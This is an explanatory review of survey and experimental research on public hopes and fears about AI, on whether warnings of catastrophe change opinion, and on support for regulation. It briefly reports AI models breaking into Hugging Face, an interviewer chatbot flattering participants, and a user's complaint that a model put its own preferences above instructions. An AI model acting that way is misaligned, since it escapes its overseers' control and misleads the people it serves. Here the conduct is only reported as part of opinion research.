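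*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) tested these ideas on 1,078 people from an online panel, weighted to represent the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI saw all eight ideas in random order, without labels such as "hope" or "fear." The statement for dominance was about smarter weapons that strengthen "our military power," and the one for uprising was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." People rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and separately rated how likely it was to come true. The table counts ratings of 1 to 3 as concerned, and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

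| Idea | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease (hope) | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Immortality (hope) | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Gratification (hope) | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Twice as many people were concerned about dominance as were excited about it, so the public hardly saw it as a hope. Cave and colleagues suggested that people may not identify with "their" military or may feel they have no control over it. If so, this pair combines the fear that someone will gain too much power through AI with the fear that AI itself will.

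Cave and colleagues found that people had heard of each hope about as often as its matching fear, which they took as some support for the pairs. The largest gap was between dominance, which 30% had heard of, and uprising, which 44% had heard of. Similar totals don't show that the same people have both feelings, and the bipolar rating scale could not record mixed feelings about a single idea.

In the survey's open questions, 7.7% of people expressed anxiety when asked to describe AI to a friend, some with just a word such as "scary" or "creepy." Almost 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. About three in ten said nobody would ask for their views, and as many said they lacked the technical knowledge. Others thought that technology advances whatever anyone does, or that companies decide. One person wrote, "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial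 Intelligence."

This sense of powerlessness may be one reason people want rules from governments they do not trust, since they see no other way to affect what developers do. According to research on dread, feeling powerless should also make AI more frightening. Cave and colleagues did not report whether people who felt powerless were more afraid than others, so their survey can't confirm this.

### What people mention unprompted

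When people name their own fears, fewer mention loss of control than polls on the subject would suggest. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), respondents rated AI's risks and benefits separately, then gave their main reason in their own words. The survey found that 57% of adults rated the risks as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% did both. Those who rated AI negatively most often said it erodes human abilities and connections. Among people who saw high risks, 17% mentioned loss of control over the technology, 11% malicious use and 9% job losses, according to New Space Economy (2025). That 17% is about one in ten of all adults.

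A year later, one in three Americans told Quinnipiac that they worried more about autonomous AI agents harming humanity than about people using AI to harm it. Events in between may explain part of the difference, but the type of question probably matters more. People asked for one main reason name whatever comes to mind first, so the one-in-ten figure shows how prominent the fear was rather than how many people had it.

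*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports what 330 Americans wrote about both their fears and their hopes for AI on a website built for the study. The participants matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. They mentioned job losses 144 times, irresponsible use of AI 66 times, misinformation 55 times and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. Those 49 mentions came from at most 15% of participants. The most common hopes were for better medicine and other social services (74 mentions) and for help with repetitive tasks (65). Moreira and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the public fears AI getting out of control, but participants mentioned job losses about three times as often.

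Participants then read the views of people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The researchers had drawn 20 hopes and 20 fears from interviews with these people and turned them into goals. Participants saw ten random pairs of goals, imagined themselves ten years in the future, and chose the goal in each pair that they wished "we spent the money on."

| Rank out of 40 | Goal |
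|---|---|
| 1 | Ensure AI upholds human and fundamental rights |
| 2 | Use AI to achieve scientific breakthroughs |
| 3 | Avoid letting AI operate without human oversight |
| 4 | Set clear objectives and strict guardrails for AI |
| 6 | Prevent AI from destroying humanity |
| 9 | Prevent centralizing power from AI in few hands |
| 40 | Avoid AI slowing down due to stringent regulations |

Control of AI ranked near the top here, alongside the hope for scientific breakthroughs. Few participants had mentioned losing control of AI unprompted, but many seem to have taken it seriously once others raised it. The ranking is also easier to influence than the unprompted answers, because participants had just read at least five influential people's hopes and fears. The exact ranks are uncertain too, since each goal appeared in about 165 comparisons and chance alone could reverse neighboring ranks.

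Moreira and colleagues also subtracted each participant's fear rating from their hope rating, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and found an average difference of +0.8. Like a bipolar question, this shows only the balance between hope and fear.

Some people express both enthusiasm and fear in a single answer. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of open answers from eight countries, one respondent found AI interesting and useful but worried about lost jobs and about AI becoming "smart enough to take over and control us." Yet of the 2,129 people whose answers expressed worry, only 13% thought AI would be mostly good for society. That figure leaves out anyone with mixed feelings who saw a lot of good in AI but didn't expect it to outweigh the harm.

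Even people with clearly positive attitudes to AI may want limits on it. For *AI Narratives* (2024), Hammerschmidt, Passlack and colleagues put open questions to 151 AI users, most of them German speakers, in February 2023. Using separate rating questions, they classed 78% of the users as ambivalent, 15% as positive and 7% as negative. When asked whether AI needs limits, about four in five of the positive group said yes. One wrote that AI "should not take over the important things of humanity" and gave weapons as an example. But the positive group had only 23 members, and they were asked about limits rather than raising the idea themselves. The researchers had also excluded people who had little awareness of AI or had never used an AI assistant, which may have raised the share classed as ambivalent.

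### 80,508 interviews

Anthropic collected open answers on a much larger scale. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with an account for Claude, its chatbot, to a conversation of 10 to 15 minutes about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude conducted the interviews itself, asking a fixed set of questions and improvising follow-ups.

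The main question about hopes was what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then asked whether AI had ever taken a step toward that vision, and 81% said it had. The main question about fears was whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value."

Claude also sorted the answers, assigning each person one main hope and every concern they had raised, an average of 2.3. The most common hope (18.8%) was that AI would take over routine tasks and free people for more demanding work. Many who first mentioned productivity said, after a follow-up question, that they wanted more time with their families. The table shows the five most common concerns, plus existential risk.

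| Concern | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Mistakes, false citations, time spent checking |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% | Unemployment, inequality, stagnant wages |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI deciding without oversight, passive humans, forced adoption |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Lost skills, less critical thinking |
| Governance | 14.7% | Missing laws, unclear liability, weak democratic oversight |
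| Existential risk | 6.7% | Uncontrollable or superintelligent AI, extinction |

The 6.7% probably understates the fear of losing control, because Anthropic counts worries about AI deciding without oversight under autonomy. But the 21.9% for autonomy overstates it, since that category also includes worries about people growing passive and companies forcing people to use AI. One Japanese student in this category feared AI's influence on them, rather than a runaway system. The student felt that Claude was "drawing the line" and that even their opinions no longer seemed their own. Between 21.9% and 28.6% of interviewees raised at least one of the two concerns, depending on how many raised both.

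Only 14.7% of interviewees mentioned governance, although large majorities support regulation when pollsters ask about it. Jobs also came up less often than in Anthropic's survey of the American public, where 64% of respondents marked them as a worry. The interviewees were a different group, but they also had no list of worries to prompt them. Another 11.7% complained that AI was too restricted, nearly twice as many as mentioned existential risk. This group may include supporters of regulation, since a person can want both a less cautious chatbot and stricter rules for the company that makes it.

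Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. It had more participants than the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimony or the World Bank's interviews with poor people, which each included about 60,000. But The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* cautions that those projects went much deeper and had much higher stakes. A short chat about AI can show which subjects come up, but it gives people little room to explain how their views developed.

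### Comfort and dependence

Anthropic also looked for pairs of benefits and harms that come from the same ability of AI, much as Cave and Dihal had paired hopes with fears. It described five "tensions" and had Claude count how many people discussed each side anywhere in the interview.

| Benefit | Share | Harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 50% | Illusory productivity | 18% |
| Learning | 33% | Cognitive atrophy | 17% |
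| Economic empowerment | 28% | Economic displacement | 18% |
| Better decisions | 22% | Unreliability | 37% |
| Emotional support | 16% | Emotional dependence | 12% |

The two sides were most closely linked when people used AI for emotional support. An office worker in Argentina turned to AI at three in the morning while waiting for medication to work, when no psychologist was available. An American graduate student told Claude things they could not tell their partner, and said it felt like "an emotional affair." AI's constant availability comforted them both, but it can also make the habit hard to break.

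Anthropic reports that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Of all interviewees, 16% raised the benefit, 12% raised the harm, and 22% raised at least one, so about 16 + 12 − 22 = 6% must have raised both. For every 100 interviewees, the numbers are roughly as follows.

| | Raised dependence | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raised emotional support** | 6 | 10 | 16 |
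| **Did not** | 6 | 78 | 84 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Of the 16 interviewees who valued emotional support, 6 (38%) also feared dependence, compared with 6 of the 84 (7%) who did not mention emotional support and 12% of all interviewees. Most of those who valued emotional support did not mention dependence.

The correlation in this table is

(6 × 78 − 10 × 6) / √(16 × 84 × 12 × 88) = 408 / 1,191 ≈ 0.34.

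Anthropic gives an average of 0.25 for the five tensions. The lowest was 0.16, for economic empowerment and displacement. That means about 8% of interviewees raised both economic hopes and fears, whereas about 5% would have done so if the two were unrelated.

These correlations are positive, while people's ratings of risk and benefit are usually negatively correlated. The two findings do not conflict, because the interviews measured what people talked about, not how good or bad they thought it was. Someone who uses Claude only to write software has no reason to mention either comfort or dependence. The 78 people in the table who mentioned neither account for much of the correlation. Of the 22 who mentioned comfort or dependence, only 6 mentioned both.

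Anthropic argues that the interview format cannot fully explain the links. If it did, the two sides of every tension should have come up together about equally often relative to chance. Instead, the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3.0. But this ratio also depends on how common a subject is. Half of all interviewees mentioned saving time, so the ratio for that subject could not exceed 2, even if everyone who feared illusory productivity had mentioned it. For emotional support, the limit is about 6.

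Anthropic's other argument is more persuasive. Interviewees who wanted emotional support from AI worried more about becoming too dependent on it than about not getting it.

First-hand experience seems to strengthen the link. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a newsletter article that cites the study's appendix, reports an average correlation of 0.20 when people spoke from experience and 0.07 when they speculated. It concludes that people discover AI's downsides by using it. Another possible explanation is that people describe their own experiences in more detail than their guesses, and so mention more upsides and downsides.

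Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), based on the same interviews, found a similar pattern in views about work. The people whose work AI had sped up the most were more concerned about losing their jobs to it, perhaps because they had seen how capable it was.

The five tensions show that a hope and a fear can come from the same ability. They don't show that people who are excited about powerful AI are especially afraid of it, and none of them is about AI that escapes human control or gives its owners too much power.

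### An interviewer made by the company

Of the people Anthropic interviewed, 67% were positive about AI, and the share was at least 60% in every country. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who had already found Claude worth using. The interviews left out people who had tried chatbots and given up, or refused to try them, so they can't show how many people in any country have mixed feelings, however large the sample.

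Anthropic was also studying its own customers. It tells participants that it uses their answers to improve its models and services as well as for research, so some may have treated the interview as a chance to give product feedback. That would help explain why complaints about errors and restrictions were so common. Anthropic also chose the categories and the quotations, though it included some unflattering quotations, such as a South Korean user's account of talking to Claude instead of a friend and losing the friend.

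Claude was used in almost every stage of the study. Anthropic says its researchers set the goals of such a study, then Claude drafts the interview guide, runs the interviews and feeds the results back. People may tell a machine things they would be embarrassed to tell a person, but they may also be reluctant to criticize Claude when it is the interviewer. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of fear, it could make the same mistake both in its follow-up questions and when it sorts the answers. Independent researchers could check the sorting by coding a random sample of transcripts themselves.

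A software developer who took part published the whole conversation in *anthropic research subject #80,508*. Claude praised nearly every answer, calling one "a really thoughtful distinction" and another "beautifully articulated." The developer complained about tools that rewrite a user's instructions, and said the model or its maker sometimes seemed to put its own preferences first. Claude then asked what it would mean if AI systems moved further toward "doing what they want instead of following instructions." The developer replied, "If AI is going to do what it wants, then why am I here?" The reply was at least partly a complaint about software that Claude's question had made more general, though it sounds like a fear of losing control when quoted alone.

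The order of the questions is a bigger problem for studying mixed attitudes. Claude asked everyone for a hope and then for something contrary to it, so finding both in the same interview is unsurprising. The wording also encouraged people to name a fear that mirrored their hope. They could decline, and about 11% expressed no concern. But Anthropic left out people who did not answer the question about concerns, which makes fears look somewhat more common. A fairer test would ask a random half of the participants about their fears first, or ask everyone only for their thoughts about AI and count how many mentioned both hopes and fears.

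### A good servant

The developer wanted to be "the conductor of the symphony," with AI as a collaborator and not a replacement. Many people in group discussions reconcile their hopes and fears in the same way, by distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that replaces them. In a UK government public dialogue about the skills people will need, participants wanted AI to improve or supplement what people create, but not to replace the creative process entirely. They thought people who no longer had to create things would have less reason to think critically. They also worried about losing human contact in schools and health care.

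A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland reached a similar view in November 2025. Its organizers surveyed 734 residents and chose 40 of those who were interested, aiming for a mix of ages, cantons, education levels and degrees of interest in politics. The group met over two weekends for information sessions and discussion. *AI, good servant, bad master* (EPFL, 2025), the resulting document from the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, has a preamble based on participants' closing remarks. The preamble urges people to seize AI's "immense potential" while recognizing its risks, warns that AI may be developing "too rapidly for the pace of politics" and calls on the authorities to act without delay.

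People who think of AI as a servant can be hopeful about AI under human control and still fear AI without it. But this view assumes that people can keep AI in that role, and those who fear a system that nobody can control doubt that assumption.

From February to April 2024, a Belgian panel of 60 citizens drawn by lot discussed AI and wrote recommendations for Belgian and European politicians. Their report (Missions Publiques, 2024) opens with a participant's poem that compares the arrival of AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. People have used both for peaceful purposes and for war, and nobody could uninvent either. The comparison suggests another way to combine fear and enthusiasm, by accepting that a dangerous technology is here to stay and concentrating on what to do with it.

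Panel members have more time to think than poll respondents, but they write their conclusions together. When a joint text mentions both potential and risks, each member may believe in both, or enthusiasts may have contributed one part and skeptics the other. The Belgian panel included some individual comments at the end of its report, which preserve some of the disagreement. The Swiss members had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI than other people in Switzerland.

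A deliberative poll can avoid some of these problems, because researchers question each participant separately and compare the answers with those of people who did not join the discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 from Colorado, and control groups. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, not generative AI or systems that might escape control. Researchers could run a similar poll on more powerful AI, with separate questions about hopes and fears before and after the discussion, to see whether people become more or less torn as they learn more.

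## Experiments on how warnings change opinion

People who see AI as riskier tend to want stricter rules for it, but a poll cannot show whether the fear causes the demand. Distrust of technology companies, for example, might cause both. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads a warning, then compare the answers of people who read it with those of people who didn't. The two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the warning. This works even with volunteers from an online panel, though other people might react more or less strongly.

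Experiments can also help test whether talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Critics say it does, and that this suits technology companies. If they are right, worry about these harms should fall as fear of powerful AI grows.

### Five headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

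Each participant was in one of four groups. The first read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, meaning AI's threats to humanity as a whole. The second read about immediate risks, the third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style uniform by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed these ratings compared with the control group.

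| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
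| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they corrected the p-values for the number of tests. Only the figures in bold stayed below 0.05.

The warnings made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on the five-point scale, equivalent to 28 of every 100 people moving up one point. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and after the correction it could be due to chance.

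The best evidence for distraction is the effect of −0.42 in the second study, which had a corrected p-value of 0.051. Losing a job may seem less serious just after reading about the end of humanity. But the same headlines also seemed to make people think immediate harm was more likely, and neither effect appeared again in the larger third study. The estimates and p-values from that study imply margins of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a drop of more than about 0.2 points in the perceived impact or likelihood of immediate harm is improbable. This is better evidence against distraction than the lack of a significant result alone.

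People in the third study also thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two about the same, which is odd if existential harm could mean the end of humanity. They may have given a high rating to anything serious, in which case the impact question was a poor measure of differences between serious harms.

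None of these three questions measures how worried people are. A person can raise their estimate of what AI could do without becoming more worried. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, so that more fear of losing control must mean less concern about bias or jobs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

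Talk of extinction could also distract ministries and foundations, which a survey of the public would miss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several of these possibilities and finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without such talk.

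It is unclear whether the warnings also made AI seem less useful, as the affect heuristic would predict. Hoes and Gilardi asked every group to rate AI's benefits, but in their article they estimate only the effects on perceived risk. Their data are public, so other researchers could check.

### Longer warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave a group of Americans excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks from AI. One warned that AI's abilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons." The 97 people who passed a reading test became more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident that safety testing works.

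Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit a change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for views on AI's impact on society and 37 for views on safety testing, which is very strong evidence of a change in both. The evidence was inconclusive on whether fear of losing control changed. With 97 people, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

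The result for safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the second set tended to draw more doubtful answers, confidence would have dropped even without a warning to read. The questions on losing control also differed before and after, in a fixed order.

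Most of the experiment instead tested whether humanlike language changes what people think of AI. Another 718 participants read neutral articles about chatbot technology or recommendation systems. Some versions said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think," while others referred to the mechanisms behind the models. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. At least in one sitting, people seem to respond more to what a text claims about AI than to whether it describes AI as a kind of person.

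*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterward, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, and 96% wanted the risk to be a global priority. For comparison, the paper cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with a statement to that effect, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Much of the difference may come from who chooses to attend such an event. The study also had no comparison group, so even changes of opinion during the event are hard to attribute to the arguments.

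### Jobs, children and extinction

A warning can change what people believe without making them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers want to mobilize the public to demand policies that reduce AI's risks, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which also studied which groups would be easiest to win over.

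An October 2025 experiment tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). A message scored above zero if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

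Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, while inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that left a user doubting what was real, did so badly that it pulled the mental health theme's average down from about zero. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher.

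Many people fear losing control of AI, despite the low score. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about it. In their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Fear of losing control seems to be about as common as the fears that scored higher, so something else probably explains its low score.

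They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble relating to a danger nobody has experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these habits shape reactions to AI, though all three explanations are plausible. A feeling of powerlessness could have the same effect. Most people in the British survey by Cave and colleagues thought they could not influence how AI develops, and people who believe that have little reason to sign a petition about it, however frightened they are.

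A high score doesn't prove that people will act, either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A more direct test would show each message to a separate random group and count how many people in each signed a real petition. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their outcomes but don't report the result in their article.

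The message test also came nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In Navigator Research's polls, AI became a much higher political priority between August and October 2026, during weeks of news about the break-in and calls for a slowdown. People may respond more to news of an actual loss of control than to predictions of one.

Focus groups held in July and August fit this idea. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk. One narrative in favor of guardrails worked with all of them. It began with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and privacy, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and then to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would agree, but these suggest that a campaigner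 can raise both present harms and loss of control.

### Describing the benefits

If people judge AI's risks and benefits from a single feeling, reading about its benefits to them should also make it seem less dangerous. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a similar idea on 2,142 Americans. Two groups read that AI can save energy, two read about how much energy it uses, and a control group read neither. Within each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a journalist, but the source made almost no difference.

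| Change compared with the control group, in points | Text on benefits | Text on harms |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected effect on the environment | **+20.5** | **−29.4** |
| Its expected effect on one's own life | +3.3 | **−5.7** |
| Its expected effect on one's own work | −2.3 | **−5.7** |
| Its expected effect on humanity | +1.8 | **−10.5** |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | **+5.4** |

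The figures in bold were statistically significant, although those for people's own lives and work depended on which other characteristics the researchers controlled for. Both texts considerably changed ratings of AI's environmental effect, which ran from −100 to 100. Only the bad news also affected views of AI in general.

The positive texts described energy savings in buildings, whereas the negative ones were about AI technology more broadly, which gave readers more reason to generalize from them. The results therefore don't establish that people generalize more from warnings than from promises.

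The experiment also leaves the question about perceived risk partly unanswered. Its scale ran from "negative" to "positive," so a higher score could mean that people saw more benefit, less harm or both. Hoes and Gilardi's data would allow a better test, because one group read only about benefits and then rated risks separately.

Together, the positive messages lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Brodeur and colleagues summarize this as a drop in support, but it was not significant. Only the journalist's version had a significant effect, a drop of 6 points. The control group's support averaged about 42, so even people who had just read about AI's benefits still clearly favored stricter rules.

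The effects on people's plans were less consistent. Reading about benefits made people more interested in AI-enabled thermostats but did not change how much they intended to use AI in the future. Reading about harms lowered intended future use but did not reduce interest in the thermostats.

### Adding safeguards

Hearing about a safeguard might make people more willing to accept AI, or it might remind them of the risks. Poll questions that differ only in the safeguards they describe offer some evidence. In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether to ban or allow local data centers.

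| Alternative to a ban | Ban data centers | Allow them |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Acceptance more than doubled when guardrails were included. The pattern was even stronger for advanced AI itself. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

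Voters could have given these answers without changing their minds. A voter who likes regulated data centers best, a ban second and unregulated data centers least would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 19% (57 − 38) chose the ban in the first but not in the second, when guardrails were available. Their acceptance of data centers seems to depend on rules.

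It is less clear which rules matter to these voters. The guardrails covered safety, security and transparency, but also job protections such as retraining, and some voters may have cared only about the job protections. The question also let people assume the guardrails would be enforced. With an actual law, they would have to believe that someone will enforce it, which is harder when few people trust the government or the companies. The poll therefore shows that promised safeguards can make a project more acceptable, but not that announcing real ones changes opinion.

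### Innovation and rival countries

Most people tell pollsters they would accept slower progress in return for safety, but asking about this in a single question makes the trade-off obvious. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a less direct method, a conjoint experiment. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose from pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

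Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal (roughly 56% compared with 44%), about four times the effect of either of the other two features. If the features of the two proposals varied independently, half of all pairs would have had the same objective, so safety could not have decided between them. In the other half, the one that put safety first would have won about 62% of the time, since (50% + 62%) / 2 = 56%.

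That preference is clear but weaker than in some American polls, where eight in ten choose caution over speed. The conjoint figure is probably closer to how much safety matters to people when they also have other things to consider. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance (p = 0.072). In every country, the proposals presented the loss of innovation only in abstract terms, and none asked people to accept a higher price or a later cure.

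Foreign rivals were not among the features either, and no randomized experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether naming China weakens Americans' support for rules. A 2018 survey by the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) included an experiment on messages about an arms race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concludes that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs, but the experiment is too old to show how Americans would react now.

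In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, though they were more opposed than other voters. Every respondent heard about China, so the poll cannot show how many more would have supported the rules if China had not been mentioned.

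In an undated poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked people which policies they preferred, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then repeated the question. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, though two-thirds still did not choose that option. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some of the increase could come from people guessing what the pollster wanted.

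Worry about China and support for oversight often go together. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the research organization RAND. On ten-point scales, 78% rated the monitoring of the most capable AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI that high, so at least half did both. People more worried about China were no more likely to think oversight unnecessary, though they were more inclined to trust the US government or private firms to run advanced AI. These are correlations, and hearing a politician argue that rules will hand victory to China could still change some minds.

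### How long a change lasts

Participants in these experiments usually answer within minutes of reading. Their answers show that a text can change opinion, but the change might disappear by the next morning. It might also grow if people see the same message repeatedly, and Hou and colleagues warn that even small effects could then matter. Researchers would have to question the same people weeks later to find out whether the change lasts or grows.

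The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same Americans twice in 2026 and found that opinions about AI are moderately stable over a few months. This suggests that most of what people read about AI in an ordinary month does little to change overall opinion, but it provides little evidence about how opinion would respond in an extraordinary month.

By 2024, participants, including those in comparison groups, had already lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT and the risk of human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, not of hearing the warning for the first time. People who had already changed their minds in 2023 may have been unlikely to change them much further.

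In daily life, people encounter warnings about AI alongside good news and can ignore both. In an experiment, researchers pay participants to read a one-sided text to the end. The text may therefore have a larger effect in a survey than in a newspaper, where the next page might carry a story about an AI system that finds cancers. However, a survey cannot reproduce a warning that friends, politicians and broadcasters all discuss for weeks.

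This makes it hard to apply the results to the sharp rise in concern among Americans between December 2022 and August 2023. The experiments show that warnings of catastrophe can change beliefs about what AI might do, which makes it more plausible that such warnings contributed to the rise. They cannot show how much the warnings contributed.
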